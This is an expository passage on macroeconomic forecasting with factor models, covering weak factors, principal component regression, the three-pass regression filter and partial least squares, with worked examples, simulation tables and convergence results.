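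These spurious loadings are tiny, but a t-test will detect them given enough data, so a larger sample makes the count less accurate. Bailey and colleagues simulated 200 series with two hidden factors, one that moved all the series and one of strength 0.75, which moved about 53. They estimated the factors one after the other. The weaker factor's estimated strength averaged 0.89 with 60 periods, 0.96 with 120 and 0.98 with 200. The estimate for the stronger factor was almost exactly right.

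For hidden factors, they therefore rely mainly on the strength of the strongest factor, using the average of all the series as a stand-in for that factor. In 187 quarterly US macroeconomic series, this strength was 0.96 for 1988–2007 and 0.93 for 1988–2019, which means the factor affected about 155 and 130 series. Even the strongest factor seems to have no effect on a good part of the panel.

Wei and Zhang are more optimistic. They show that principal components mix very little of a strong factor into a weaker one when the two differ enough in strength, as in the credit example, where the spurious loadings were only 0.045. They ignore every loading smaller than $1/\sqrt{\ln(NT)}$ in absolute value and count the rest. For 122 standardized series and 671 months, the threshold is 0.30. They applied this method to 181 quarterly US series and found five factors in each half of the sample.

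| Rank by strength | 1959–1989: strength | Series moved | 1989–2021: strength | Series moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.83 | 75 | 0.89 | 101 |
| 2 | 0.82 | 69 | 0.78 | 59 |
| 3 | 0.76 | 51 | 0.77 | 55 |
| 4 | 0.65 | 29 | 0.65 | 30 |
| 5 | 0.57 | 19 | 0.58 | 20 |

The component with the largest variance was not always the one that affected the most series. The lowest strength estimates may also be too high. In simulations with 200 series and 200 periods, the average estimate for a factor of true strength 0.60 was 0.69, and more than a third of the series assigned to it did not belong there.

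However, the threshold eliminates a factor whose loadings are all small. The factor with a loading of 0.15 on all 122 series has an estimated strength of zero with the threshold and 0.99 with the t-test count. If the two measures differ this much, the factor probably has small loadings on many series.

Another approach is to look for the rotation that makes the loadings as sparse as possible. Freyaldenhoven does this in a separate paper and tests whether the resulting loadings are sparser than one would expect without local factors. The test gave strong evidence of local factors in both economic applications.

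### Factors that reach some series late

All these methods measure how series move together within the same month. If a shock moves most series one month and a few consumer prices again the next, then in the second month it acts as a factor that moves only those prices.

In *The Canonical Decomposition of Factor Models*, Gersing, Barigozzi and colleagues (2026) measure how much of each series weak factors explain. They calculate the part that common shocks explain, including shocks from earlier months, and subtract the part that the current month's pervasive factors explain. In a panel of monthly US series, the difference was about 10 percent of the variance of the unemployment rate and of consumer price inflation, but less than 2 percent for industrial production.

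Gersing and colleagues call these factors weak, but they are extremely weak in the terms used here because the sum of their squared loadings is bounded. The paper's subtitle is *Weak Factors are Everywhere*, and its theory does imply that any panel whose series are correlated over time contains some. How much they matter depends on the series, as industrial production shows. The 10 percent is also a share of the variance explained, not a gain in forecasting.

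### Strength belongs to the panel

A factor's strength depends on which series the forecaster has collected. A factor that moves 11 series has a strength of 0.50 in a panel of 122. Adding 126 unrelated series lowers its strength to 0.43, while dropping 61 unrelated series from the original panel raises it to 0.58. In a panel of only those 11 series, its strength is 1. The factor and its relation to the target are the same in every case.

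Freyaldenhoven's theory supports Boivin and Ng's finding that more data can make the estimated factors worse, because it ties the precision of an estimated factor to its strength.

Giglio, Xiu and Zhang (2021), in *Test Assets and Weak Factors*, also argue that a factor's strength depends on which portfolios are in the panel. A factor that tracks how easily investors can trade may be weak among portfolios sorted by company size and value but strong among portfolios sorted by ease of trading. Similarly, removing the momentum portfolios from the panel can weaken a momentum factor, which tracks whether recent winners keep winning.

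A factor can become weaker by accident when series drop out of a dataset. The updated macroeconomic panel that Bailey and colleagues used lacks ten of the original 200 series because they were no longer available. Two of the ten, a bond spread and the excess bond premium, measured corporate credit conditions. A credit factor is therefore likely to be weaker in the updated panel than in the original, although credit markets have not changed.

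If the target depends on several factors, trimming the panel to strengthen one can weaken the others. Keeping only the 30 series most closely related to credit would raise the credit factor's strength to about 0.7, but a growth factor that moved 60 of the original 122 series might move only a few of those 30. The forecaster would need a different subset for each factor.

### Signs of a relevant weak factor

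These estimates do not use the target, so they can reveal a weak factor but not its relevance to the target. Two experiments on past data can help show whether the factor is relevant, provided each forecast uses only data available at the time.

One test is to forecast with one principal component, then two, and so on up to perhaps ten. If adding a low-ranked component noticeably reduces the forecast error, the target probably depends on a factor that explains little of the panel's variance. A single sharp fall in the error suggests that one low-ranked component captures the factor, while a slow decline over several components suggests that noise has spread the factor across them.

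The other experiment is to trim the panel, either by economic category or by dropping the series with the weakest past correlation with the target, and then extract the components again. If the forecasts improve, the dropped series may have been diluting a relevant factor. There are two checks on this:

- Drop the same number of series at random, several times. This removes affected and unaffected series in about equal proportion, so N/(Tλ) stays about the same and the forecasts should not improve much.
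- Keep a few more components from the full panel. Trimming can also help by removing series that carry a strong but irrelevant factor, which moves the relevant one up the ranking. If the extra components do as well as trimming, the problem was the ranking and not the noise.

When a forecaster tries ten different numbers of components on several panels, the best result can look impressive by luck alone, much as hindsight made Stock and Watson's inflation forecasts look better than they were. The forecaster should therefore choose the panel and number of components on one part of the sample and measure the improvement on a later part. A factor that matters mainly in crises may not improve the forecasts if neither part includes a crisis.

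## Using proxies to find the relevant factors: the three-pass regression filter and partial least squares

A forecaster who suspects that principal components rank a relevant factor too low can keep more components or look for the factor directly. Looking for it directly requires information from outside the predictors. Supervised methods get this information from a proxy, an observed series that depends on the relevant factors and perhaps on a lot of noise. The target is itself a proxy. The three-pass regression filter (3PRF), which Kelly and Pruitt published in its final form in 2015, uses proxies to extract the relevant factors with only ordinary regressions.

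Chavez-Lopez and Lee (2025), in *Quantile-Covariance Three-Pass Regression Filter*, explain why regressing the target on the proxy alone rarely works. A proxy without noise would reveal the factors perfectly, and the panel would add nothing, but noise in the proxy biases the coefficient. The panel helps because many predictors together measure the same factors with less noise.

### The three passes

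Let $z_t$ be the list of L proxies in month t. The forecaster first divides each predictor by its standard deviation, because the results depend on the predictors' scales, and then runs three rounds of OLS regressions, each with a constant:

1. Regress each predictor on the proxies over time, and keep the slopes. This takes N regressions. The slopes are a rough measure of the predictor's loadings on the factors behind the proxies.
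2. In each month, regress the values of the N predictors on their slopes, and keep the coefficients. This takes one regression per month. The coefficients are the factor estimates for that month.
3. Regress the target h months ahead on the factor estimates, and put the latest estimates into the fitted equation.

The second pass works because, when the factor rises, predictors with large slopes rise relative to those with small or negative slopes, and the size of the gap depends on how far the factor has moved.

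In their macroeconomic application, Kelly and Pruitt accounted for past values of the target by first regressing the target and every predictor on the target's last four values, then running the three passes on the residuals. The filter can easily handle missing data because each regression can use whatever observations exist, whereas principal components need an iterative procedure to fill in missing values.

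### An example by hand

Suppose a relevant factor f and an irrelevant factor g drive three predictors, with no other noise:

$$x_1 = f + g, \qquad x_2 = f - g, \qquad x_3 = -2f.$$

Next month's target is f plus an unforecastable shock of 1 or −1. The proxy is the target itself, one month ahead. The forecaster sees the first four columns of numbers in this table and calculates the last two. Leaving the predictors unstandardized keeps the numbers whole and doesn't change the forecasts here.

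| Month | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $x_3$ | Target next month | Estimated factor | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | −1 | −2 | 2 | 2.5 | 1 |
| 2 | −4 | 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | −3 | 2 | 0 | −2.5 | −1 |
| 4 | 1 | −3 | 2 | −2 | −2.5 | −1 |
| 5 | 3 | −1 | −2 | 0 | 2.5 | 1 |
| 6 | −4 | 4 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| 7 | 7 | −5 | −2 | unknown | 2.5 | 1 |

Every series averages zero over the first six months, so each slope in the first pass is the sum of the products of the series and the proxy, divided by the proxy's sum of squares, which is 10. For $x_1$ the products are 6, −4, 0, −2, 0 and 4, which add up to 4, so the slope is 0.4. The slopes for $x_2$ and $x_3$ are 0.4 and −0.8.

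The second pass regresses each month's three values on these three slopes. In month 1 this gives

$$\frac{3(0.4) - 1(0.4) - 2(-0.8)}{0.4^2+0.4^2+0.8^2} = \frac{2.4}{0.96} = 2.5.$$

In the third pass, regressing the target on the estimated factor gives a coefficient of 0.4. The forecast for month 1 is 0.4 × 2.5 = 1, which is the true value of f. The first-pass slopes are 0.4 times the true loadings because the shocks add noise to the proxy. This makes the estimated factor 2.5 times too large, and the third pass corrects the scale.

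In month 7 the irrelevant factor g jumps to 6, its largest value so far, and the forecast is still right because the three passes amount to $(x_1 + x_2 - 2x_3)/6$, in which g cancels.

The first principal component is proportional to $x_1 - x_2$, which is 2g. It explains 80 percent of the panel's variance but is uncorrelated with the target, so PCR with one component would forecast zero every month. PCR with two components would match the 3PRF exactly.

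### The same forecast in one formula

Kelly and Pruitt also combine the passes into a single expression. Take the table X, with one row per predictor and one column per month, and subtract each predictor's average over time and each month's average across predictors. Call the result D, and let $C = D'D$. This table has one row and one column per month. Its entry for two months is the sum, over all predictors, of the product of their values in those months, so it is large when the months look alike. In this notation their formula simplifies to

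$$\hat y = \bar y + CZ\,(Z'C^2Z)^{-1}Z'C\,y,$$

where y lists the target h months ahead, $\bar y$ is its average, and Z has one row per month and one column per proxy.

The right-hand side is the usual OLS formula for regressing y on CZ, so CZ must contain the estimated factors, apart from rescaling and remixing. With one proxy, the entry of CZ for month t is the sum of the proxy's values in all months, each weighted by how closely that month resembles month t. The estimated factor is therefore high in months that resemble those when the proxy was high.

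The formula also shows how the method relates to principal components. Let $p_j$ be the series of the j-th principal component of the demeaned panel D. For a single proxy z,

$$Cz = \sum_j (p_j'z)\,p_j,$$

which adds up all the components, weighting each by its covariance with the proxy. Unlike in PCR, a component that has no covariance with the proxy gets zero weight, however much variance it explains.

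The 3PRF is also a restricted form of OLS on all N predictors. With one proxy, each predictor's weight must be proportional to its first-pass slope minus the average slope, so the forecaster estimates one coefficient instead of 122. Kelly and Pruitt call the method a filter because it resembles a simplified Kalman filter, the standard tool for tracking hidden variables over time. Unlike the Kalman filter, it does not use data from earlier months to estimate the factor's current value. This loses information when N is small, but the loss vanishes as N grows, because the current month's predictors are then enough to estimate the factor accurately.

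### What a proxy must satisfy

Kelly and Pruitt model the proxies in the same way as the predictors, as $z_t = \Gamma F_t + \omega_t$, where $\Gamma$ holds the proxies' loadings and $\omega_t$ is noise. They impose three conditions on the loadings:

- The proxies have zero loadings on the irrelevant factors.
- There are as many proxies as relevant factors.
- The proxies' loadings on the relevant factors are linearly independent, so that together they span those factors. Two proxies that both follow the sum of growth and credit would not be enough to separate growth from credit.

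A proxy may be very noisy and may respond to several relevant factors at once, but the condition on irrelevant factors is strict. Suppose, in the example, that the shocks to the target happen to include a tenth of g. This part is less than 5 percent of the target's variance, and the target's correlation with g is only 0.21. The estimated factor is then proportional to f + 0.4g. Since g has 12 times the variance of f, about two-thirds of the estimated factor's variance comes from g, and the forecast captures only a third of the predictable variation. In a short sample, a strong irrelevant factor can distort the forecast this way through chance correlation with the target, even when its true coefficient is zero. With 60 months of independent data, chance correlations of about 0.13 are typical.

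The number of relevant factors depends on how the factors are defined. Kelly and Pruitt count them after choosing the factors so that they are uncorrelated over time and their loadings are uncorrelated across predictors. Suppose a target depends only on credit, but the series that respond most to credit also tend to respond most to growth. Factors chosen in this way will usually be mixtures of growth and credit, so the target will depend on both mixtures and the forecaster will need two proxies. Treating the whole predictable part of the target as a single factor doesn't avoid this because, as Kelly and Pruitt show, the loadings on that factor would generally be correlated with those on the others.

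### Proxies from economic theory

Theory sometimes suggests a better proxy than the target. Kelly and Pruitt give the example of stock returns, which are mostly unpredictable shocks over a month or a year and so make a very noisy proxy. If, in theory, expected returns move with market volatility, and the forecaster can measure volatility accurately, measured volatility is the better proxy. Both proxies lead to the same forecast in a large enough sample, but the less noisy one needs less data.

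Kelly and Pruitt took proxies for inflation from the quantity theory of money, which links inflation to the growth of output and of the money supply. They forecast inflation better with those two growth rates as proxies than with inflation itself as the proxy. This approach is risky because the theory may be wrong, and because a proxy that also responds to a strong irrelevant factor will bring that factor into the forecast.

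### Automatic proxies

The target always satisfies the condition on irrelevant factors, because by definition it does not depend on them. With one relevant factor, it is the only proxy a forecaster needs. With several, Kelly and Pruitt build the others from the forecast errors:

1. Use the target as the first proxy.
2. Run the 3PRF with all the proxies so far.
3. Subtract the fitted values from the target, and add the residual to the list of proxies.
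4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there are L proxies, then run the 3PRF with all of them.

The residual is a valid proxy because it contains the part of the relevant factors that a forecast from too few proxies leaves out, and it still has no loading on the irrelevant factors. Kelly and Pruitt prove that these proxies satisfy all three conditions when L equals the number of relevant factors.

Using the target as the only proxy is not enough when several factors are relevant, because the method weights each factor by its covariance with the target, which depends on the factor's variance as well as its coefficient. In one of their simulations, the target is the sum of three relevant factors plus noise, and the factors have standard deviations of 0.5, 1 and 2. The best forecast weights the three equally, but the 3PRF with one proxy weights them by their variances, 0.25, 1 and 4, so the largest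 factor dominates.

These weights imply that in large samples the forecast's R², the share of the target's variance it explains, should approach 85.3 percent of the R² of the infeasible best forecast. Out-of-sample results from simulated panels that also contained three irrelevant factors are close to this figure. The first column of numbers below comes from the same kind of calculation for each number of proxies.

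| Automatic proxies | Large-sample limit | N = T = 200 | N = T = 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.853 | 0.831 | 0.858 |
| 2 | 0.977 | 0.958 | 0.975 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.974 | 0.996 |

The second proxy recovers most of what the first misses, and the third adds little, although in theory it is needed. When Kelly and Pruitt gave all three relevant factors a standard deviation of 1, a single proxy reached 0.932 in the smaller panel and 0.985 in the larger one. One proxy is enough when the factors are equally strong because the covariances are then proportional to the coefficients.

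### Partial least squares

Partial least squares (PLS) is much older than the 3PRF. According to Ahn and Bae (2022), in *Forecasting with Partial Least Squares*, Wold introduced it in 1966, and it became popular in chemistry, bioinformatics and marketing before economists took it up. It builds its factors one at a time:

1. Standardize each predictor to mean zero and variance one, and start with a forecast equal to the target's average.
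2. Compute each predictor's covariance with the target h months ahead, using only months whose outcome is known. The first PLS factor is the sum of the predictors weighted by these covariances.
3. Regress the target on the factor, and add the fitted values to the forecast.
4. Regress each predictor on the factor, and replace the predictor with the residual.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 with the new predictors for each further factor.

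Ahn and Bae give an equivalent description. Let $b$ be the list of covariances between the predictors and the target, and $S$ the covariance matrix of the predictors. Then q PLS factors contain the same information as q weighted sums of the predictors with weights $b, Sb, S^2b, \dots, S^{q-1}b$. Each multiplication by $S$ gives more weight to the strong factors, and the regression can then combine the sums to undo the distortion. Ahn and Bae compute the factors with the sequential algorithm because repeated multiplication by $S$ causes numerical errors.

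They also show that the number of PLS factors needed depends on the factors' strength. If all the factors in the predictors are equally strong in large samples, one PLS factor achieves everything that PLS can. If they all differ in strength, as Kelly and Pruitt assume, the forecaster needs one PLS factor for each relevant factor. In practice the best number is often smaller, because extra PLS factors can overfit.

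Kelly and Pruitt show that PLS gives the same forecasts as the 3PRF with automatic proxies if the forecaster standardizes the predictors and omits the constants from the first two passes. Omitting the constant from the first pass makes no difference, since the predictors already have mean zero. The constant in the second pass does matter. Kelly and Pruitt consider one relevant factor f with loadings $\lambda_{i1}$, one irrelevant factor g with loadings $\lambda_{i2}$, and no uncertainty about the loadings. The two versions then estimate the factor as

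$$\text{with a constant: } f + g\,\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(\lambda_{i1},\lambda_{i2})}{\mathrm{Var}(\lambda_{i1})}, \qquad \text{without: } f + g\,\frac{E[\lambda_{i1}\lambda_{i2}]}{E[\lambda_{i1}^2]}.$$

Under their assumptions the covariance is zero, so the version with a constant recovers f. If both sets of loadings have mean 0.5 and variance 0.05, the version without a constant estimates f + 0.83g. A second PLS factor would correct this but would add another coefficient to estimate.

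The constant can also do harm. Kelly and Pruitt assume that the loadings vary across predictors, and if they hardly do, the second pass cannot separate a rise in the factor from a rise in the average of that month's predictors. The 3PRF would therefore lose the growth factor from earlier, which has a loading of 0.5 on all 122 series, while PLS would easily find it. The constant also makes the forecast depend on the arbitrary choice of each predictor's sign. Replacing an employment rate with the corresponding nonemployment rate changes the 3PRF forecast but not the PLS forecast. Since neither version is always better, a forecaster can reasonably compare the two on past data.

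### Convergence to the best forecast when factors are strong

Kelly and Pruitt prove that the 3PRF forecast converges to the infeasible best forecast as N and T grow, with no restriction on which grows faster. The number of proxies must equal the number of relevant factors, but the forecaster doesn't need to know the number of irrelevant factors, which may account for most of the variation in the predictors. They assume that every factor is strong, and weak factors slow the convergence or prevent it.

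The proof follows the three passes. With one relevant factor f, and a proxy with loading γ on it and noise ω, the slope for predictor i in the first pass converges to

$$\frac{\gamma\,\mathrm{Var}(f)}{\gamma^2\,\mathrm{Var}(f)+\mathrm{Var}(\omega)}\;\lambda_{i},$$

where $\lambda_i$ is the predictor's loading on f. The irrelevant factors do not appear in this expression because they are uncorrelated with the proxy. Noise in the proxy shrinks all the slopes by the same proportion, as it did in the example, where the fraction was 0.4.

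An irrelevant factor can move the predictors a lot, but it moves them in proportion to their loadings on that factor, which are uncorrelated with the slopes. With many predictors, its effect on the second-pass regression coefficient therefore averages out, along with the idiosyncratic components. This leaves a rescaled version of f, and the third pass estimates the right scale.

PCR converges to the same forecast as the 3PRF if the forecaster keeps enough components, so the theorem does not show that the 3PRF forecasts better. The 3PRF needs fewer factors in the final regression, but this helps only a little if the panel has few factors in total. By the OLS formula from earlier, estimating six coefficients instead of one with 240 months of data adds only about 2 percent of σ² to the squared forecast error. This comparison also leaves out that the 3PRF uses the target to choose the weights,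 so it can fit some of the target's noise. The 3PRF has its clearest advantage when the forecaster would otherwise keep too few components.

### Simulated comparisons with principal components

Kelly and Pruitt's main simulations compare the two methods. They drew all factors, loadings and shocks from standard normal distributions and set the R² of the infeasible best forecast to 50 percent. The table shows each method's median R² over 1,000 simulations, divided by the R² of the infeasible best forecast, when there are three relevant and three irrelevant factors.

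| Method | N = 100, T = 200 | N = 500, T = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| PCR, 1 component | 0.19 | 0.24 |
| PCR, 3 components | 0.70 | 0.76 |
| PCR, 6 components | 1.00 | 1.03 |
| 3PRF, 1 automatic proxy | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| 3PRF, 2 automatic proxies | 1.00 | 1.05 |
| 3PRF, 3 automatic proxies | 1.03 | 1.12 |

With the same number of factors, the 3PRF does far better than PCR. With one factor, the ratio in the first panel is 0.91 for the 3PRF and 0.19 for PCR. Kelly and Pruitt conclude that irrelevant factors substantially damage PCR, but this is true only if the forecaster keeps too few components. With all six components, PCR matches the infeasible best forecast. In a simpler design with one relevant and one irrelevant factor, 100 predictors and 200 periods, the 3PRF with one proxy and PCR with two components both reached 0.98.

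No method can beat the infeasible best forecast on average in new data, so ratios above 1 suggest that the R² measures fit to the data used for estimation, where a method gains by fitting noise. In the panel with only 100 periods, the ratio is 1.12 for the 3PRF with three proxies and 1.03 for PCR with six components, so the 3PRF seems to fit more noise with half as many factors.

The design also favors the 3PRF with a single proxy because all six factors have the same distribution and so are about equally strong. One proxy is enough in this special case. The simulation described earlier, with factors of unequal size, is a harder test, and its results are out-of-sample.

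### Variants for quantiles, changing loadings and nonlinear relations

The 3PRF forecasts the average outcome. Central banks also want to forecast bad outcomes, such as the 10th percentile of output growth. An existing extension of the method to quantiles, partial quantile regression, can extract only one factor. Chavez-Lopez and Lee get around this limit by changing the proxies:

1. The first proxy equals 1 in months when the target is above its overall 10th percentile and 0 otherwise.
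2. The first two passes of the 3PRF, run as usual with OLS, turn this proxy into a factor.
3. A quantile regression of the target on the factor gives a 10th percentile for each month. The second proxy equals 1 when the target is above that month's figure and 0 otherwise.
4. After adding as many proxies as needed in this way, the forecaster runs a quantile regression on the resulting factors.

The number of proxies must be large enough to cover every factor that affects any part of the target's distribution. For example, a factor that changes only the target's volatility has no effect on the median, but the proxies for the median still respond to it.

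Chavez-Lopez and Lee tested the method by simulating panels with seven factors, three of them relevant, and forecasting the 10th percentile. Their method with three factors gave the best forecasts in many cases. Its advantage was clearest when the idiosyncratic components were highly correlated across series and over time, because some of that correlation then shows up in the principal components as extra factors. When the correlation was low, a quantile regression on seven principal components did slightly better.

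*Time Varying Three Pass Regression Filter* lets the relations between factors, predictors and target change over time. It estimates them with kernel methods, which typically give more weight to observations close to the date in question, and it includes a time-varying version of PLS as a special case.

*Kernel Three Pass Regression Filter* (Jat and Padha, 2024) allows the relations to be nonlinear. The predictors enter the closed formula only through the table C, which compares each pair of months by adding up products. Kernel methods in this second sense replace these sums with a nonlinear measure of similarity, so a forecaster can allow for many nonlinear effects without listing them. Jat and Padha report that their version matches or beats established models at short horizons and does significantly better at long ones.

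## How weak factors slow or defeat proxy-based forecasts

Kelly and Pruitt's proof that the 3PRF converges to the infeasible best forecast assumes that every factor is strong. Padha and Lee (2025), in *Forecasting Using Supervised Factors and Idiosyncratic Elements*, drop this assumption and let the relevant and irrelevant factors differ in strength. The forecast still converges, but more slowly, when the relevant factors are moderately weak. It can fail when an irrelevant factor is much stronger.

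### The conditions for convergence

Let $\alpha_f$ be the strength of the relevant factors and $\alpha_g$ the strength of the strongest irrelevant factor, meaning that their squared loadings sum to roughly $N^{\alpha_f}$ and $N^{\alpha_g}$, respectively. Padha and Lee measure loadings as deviations from the average loading because the filter's second pass includes a constant.

They need the sample to be long enough for the number of predictors:

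$$\frac{N^{1-\alpha_f}}{T}\;\longrightarrow\;0.$$

T must be large relative to $N^{1-\alpha_f}$, a condition that always holds when the relevant factors are strong. With 2,000 predictors and $\alpha_f$ = 1/2, $N^{1-\alpha_f}$ is about 45.

They also need the irrelevant factors not to be too strong:

$$\frac{N^{\alpha_g-\alpha_f}}{\sqrt T}\;\longrightarrow\;0 \quad\text{and}\quad \alpha_f > \frac{\alpha_g}{2}.$$

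This condition holds automatically if the relevant factors are at least as strong as the irrelevant ones, but it matters when they are weaker. For example, suppose there are 200 predictors and 100 months of data. A relevant factor f has loadings of 1 or −1 on 20 predictors, and an irrelevant factor g has loadings of 1 or −1 on all 200. Each factor's signs are balanced, and the two sets of signs are unrelated. The proxy has a true covariance of 1 with f and 0 with g, but over 100 months its sample covariance with g is typically about 0.1 by chance.

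The first-pass slope of each predictor is then proportional to its loading on f plus 0.1 times its loading on g. The second pass adds up the predictors weighted by these slopes. The sum contains 20f and 0.1 × 200g = 20g, so half of the estimated factor's variance comes from g. If f also moved all 200 predictors, the sum would be 200f + 20g, and g would account for about 1 percent of the variance.

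### The rate of convergence

Padha and Lee prove that the errors in the estimated factors, their coefficients and the forecast all shrink at the same rate, which is the largest of four terms:

| Term | Where the error comes from |
|---|---|
| $1/\sqrt{T}$ | Estimating coefficients from T months |
| $1/N^{\alpha_f/2}$ | Noise that remains after averaging across the predictors that f moves |
| $N^{\alpha_g-\alpha_f}/\sqrt{T}$ | Chance correlation between the proxy and g, as in the example |
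| $N^{\alpha_g/2-\alpha_f}$ | Overlap between the noise in the first-pass slopes and the loadings on g |

The overlap term is probably larger than it needs to be, because Padha and Lee's proof does not use the fact that noise in the slopes shrinks as the sample gets longer. If the noise is independent over time and of the factors, the term should be $\sqrt{T}$ times smaller, which would put it below the chance-correlation term. The requirement that $\alpha_f$ exceed $\alpha_g/2$ may then be stricter than necessary.

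When all factors are strong, the forecast's convergence rate is the larger of $1/\sqrt{T}$ and $1/\sqrt{N}$. Kelly and Pruitt gave the rate as $1/\sqrt{T}$, which Padha and Lee show is wrong. The $1/\sqrt{N}$ term matters because averaging 122 predictors leaves some noise in the estimate of the latest month's factor, and a longer history does not remove it.

The rate also requires a longer sample than convergence does. T must be at least of order $N^{2(1-\alpha_f)}$, which is 2,000 months with 2,000 predictors and $\alpha_f = 1/2$. When N and T grow in proportion, this condition fails if any relevant factor has strength below 1/2.

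### Comparison with principal component regression

Padha and Lee compare the 3PRF with a PCR that keeps as many components as there are factors. Each component is a mixture of the true factors, so the forecast depends on all the components, including the least accurate. In their analysis, the weakest factor in the panel determines PCR's convergence rate, even if that factor is irrelevant to the target. The 3PRF doesn't have to estimate the irrelevant factors, but the strongest of them contaminates its slopes.

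The table evaluates the formulas for 100 predictors and 100 months. The formulas leave out constants, so the values are useful only for comparison.

| $\alpha_f$ | $\alpha_g$ | $1/\sqrt{T}$ | Remaining noise | Chance correlation | Overlap | 3PRF rate | PCR rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.05 | **0.10** | **0.20** |
| 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.20 | **0.20** | **0.20** |
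| 0.7 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.40 | **0.40** | **0.20** |

The 3PRF converges faster than PCR when the relevant factors are stronger than the irrelevant ones, at the same rate when their strengths are equal, and more slowly when all the irrelevant factors are stronger. In the last case, quadrupling both N and T cuts the 3PRF's error by about 24 percent and PCR's by about 38 percent, so more data widens the relative gap between the two errors.

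A separate derivation of the PCR rate supports these figures. *Diffusion index forecasts under weaker loadings* (2025) gives six terms for the rate when all factors have the same strength. With a strength of 0.7, 100 predictors and 100 months, the largest term is also 0.20.

Padha and Lee argue against keeping only the first component, even when the relevant factor is the strongest, because that component still contains some of the irrelevant factor and the contamination disappears slowly. Even under Freyaldenhoven's stricter assumptions, the error shrinks no faster than $1/N^{\alpha_f/4}$. For a strong relevant factor and 100 predictors, that rate is 0.32, which is worse than keeping both components.

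When some irrelevant factors are stronger than the relevant ones and others are weaker, Padha and Lee's theory does not rank the 3PRF and PCR. The strongest irrelevant factors slow the 3PRF, while the weakest slow PCR if the forecaster keeps their components, and dropping those components brings back the mixing problem. Padha and Lee consider it improbable that every irrelevant factor is stronger than the relevant ones, since most panels contain several irrelevant factors, and they think the case that favors the 3PRF is likely for many economic targets. But the same reasoning implies that the mixed case is the usual one. For inflation after 1990, for example, the strongest factor in FRED-MD was irrelevant.

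PCR's rate is only an upper bound on its error, because a noisy component hardly affects the forecast if its coefficient is close to zero.

### Why supervision does not remove the noise

In the same one-factor example, Giglio and colleagues proved that the PLS forecast shrinks by exactly the same proportion as the fixed-weight PCR forecast. Both converge to 1/(1+δ) of their proper size, where δ = N/(N0·T). Supervision therefore does not remove the shrinkage in this example, although people often say it rescues factors too weak for principal components.

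The earlier panel has 60 months of data on 2,000 predictors, 100 of which respond to the factor, with δ = 1/3. The target equals the factor, so the supervision is perfect. The PLS weights, which are covariances with the target, are about 1 for the 100 affected predictors. The other 1,900 have a true covariance of zero, but their sample covariances over 60 months are typically about $1/\sqrt{60}$ = 0.13 in size by chance.

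Each useless predictor gets a small weight, but there are many of them. The squared covariances from the factor add up to 100. Those from noise in all 2,000 predictors, including the 100 useful ones, add up to 2,000/60 ≈ 33. The ratio of the two is δ.

As with PCR, the weights contain each past month's noise and then multiply that same noise. In PLS the noise enters the weights in proportion to the month's target, so in past months the estimated factor is proportional to

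$$f_t + \delta\,y_{t+h},$$

the true factor plus δ times the outcome the forecaster is trying to predict. In the latest month the noise is new, so the estimate is proportional to $f_T$ alone. When the target equals the factor, the forecast is therefore 75 percent of its proper size, as it was for PCR.

Real targets also contain an unforecastable shock. If its variance is v times that of the factor's contribution, the same calculation gives a forecast of

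$$\frac{1+\delta+\delta v}{(1+\delta)^2+\delta^2 v}$$

times the proper size in large samples. The shock doesn't change the size of the PCR forecast. For δ = 1/3:

| Share of the target's variance that the factor explains | PCR forecast as a share of its proper size | PLS forecast as a share of its proper size | Share of predictable variance that PLS loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 75% | 75% | 6% |
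| 50% | 75% | 88% | 1% |
| 25% | 75% | 111% | 1% |
| 10% | 75% | 156% | 31% |

In the middle rows PLS is more accurate than PCR, but only because two errors, shrinkage and overfitting, offset each other. The noisier the target, the more the PLS factor tracks past shocks, which makes the regression coefficient too large. For a target that is very hard to forecast, this overfitting is worse than the shrinkage.

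Giglio and colleagues show that PLS can overfit when the panel has no factors and the right forecast is zero. If N and T grow in proportion, a PCR forecast with one component shrinks toward zero, but a one-factor PLS forecast does not. In *A non-asymptotic analysis of the single component PLS regression*, Castelli, Gannaz and Marteau (2023) test the PLS factor before bounding the forecast error. Such a test is a sensible precaution in a panel with no factors.

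Giving useless predictors less weight doesn't solve the problem if they all stay in the average. Hounyo and Li found the same bias in a method that scales predictors by their link to the target but keeps them all.

Supervision helps when the noise variance changes over time. According to Giglio and colleagues' formula, the PLS factor multiplies the true factor in each month by 1 + δ times that month's noise variance. In the earlier example, where the noise variance was 5 instead of 1 in one month of turmoil, PLS doubles the factor in that month relative to the others. This distortion is serious, but PLS still keeps the factor, which the first principal component lost.

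### PLS in a panel with a weak factor

Giglio and colleagues also included PLS in the three-factor simulation in which PCR lost the third factor. The table gives the same error measure, again with 60 months of data.

| PLS factors | 200 predictors | 2,000 predictors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.34 | 1.14 |
| 2 | 0.17 | 0.55 |
| 3 | 0.37 | 0.52 |
| 4 | 0.51 | 0.67 |
| 5 | 0.70 | 0.75 |

In the smaller panel, PLS with two factors has an error of 0.17, close to the 0.15 for PCR with three components. In the larger panel, the lowest error is 0.52 for PLS and 0.65 for PCR, so PLS does better, but its error is still three times what it was in the smaller panel. With 120 months, the two methods are nearly equal, at 0.24 and 0.27.

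With one PLS factor and 2,000 predictors, the error is larger than if the forecaster had ignored the third factor. The two strong irrelevant factors probably cause this through chance correlation with the target. A second PLS factor can partly correct the error, because the target's remaining variation is negatively related to the irrelevant factors that the first PLS factor wrongly included. Padha and Lee call a single 3PRF factor a prudent choice, but it would be the worst choice here. Using more than three PLS factors increases the error again because the extra factors fit the target's noise.

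### Where each result applies

The two papers look contradictory, since Padha and Lee prove that the 3PRF converges with weak factors and Giglio and colleagues prove that PLS, which is a form of the 3PRF, does not. They don't conflict, because they cover different cases. If the relevant factor moves N0 predictors, $N^{\alpha_f}$ plays the role of N0, and Padha and Lee's condition on the sample length becomes

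$$\frac{N^{1-\alpha_f}}{T} = \frac{N}{T\,N^{\alpha_f}} \approx \delta \;\longrightarrow\; 0.$$

They assume that δ vanishes, and in that case the shrinkage 1/(1+δ) vanishes too.

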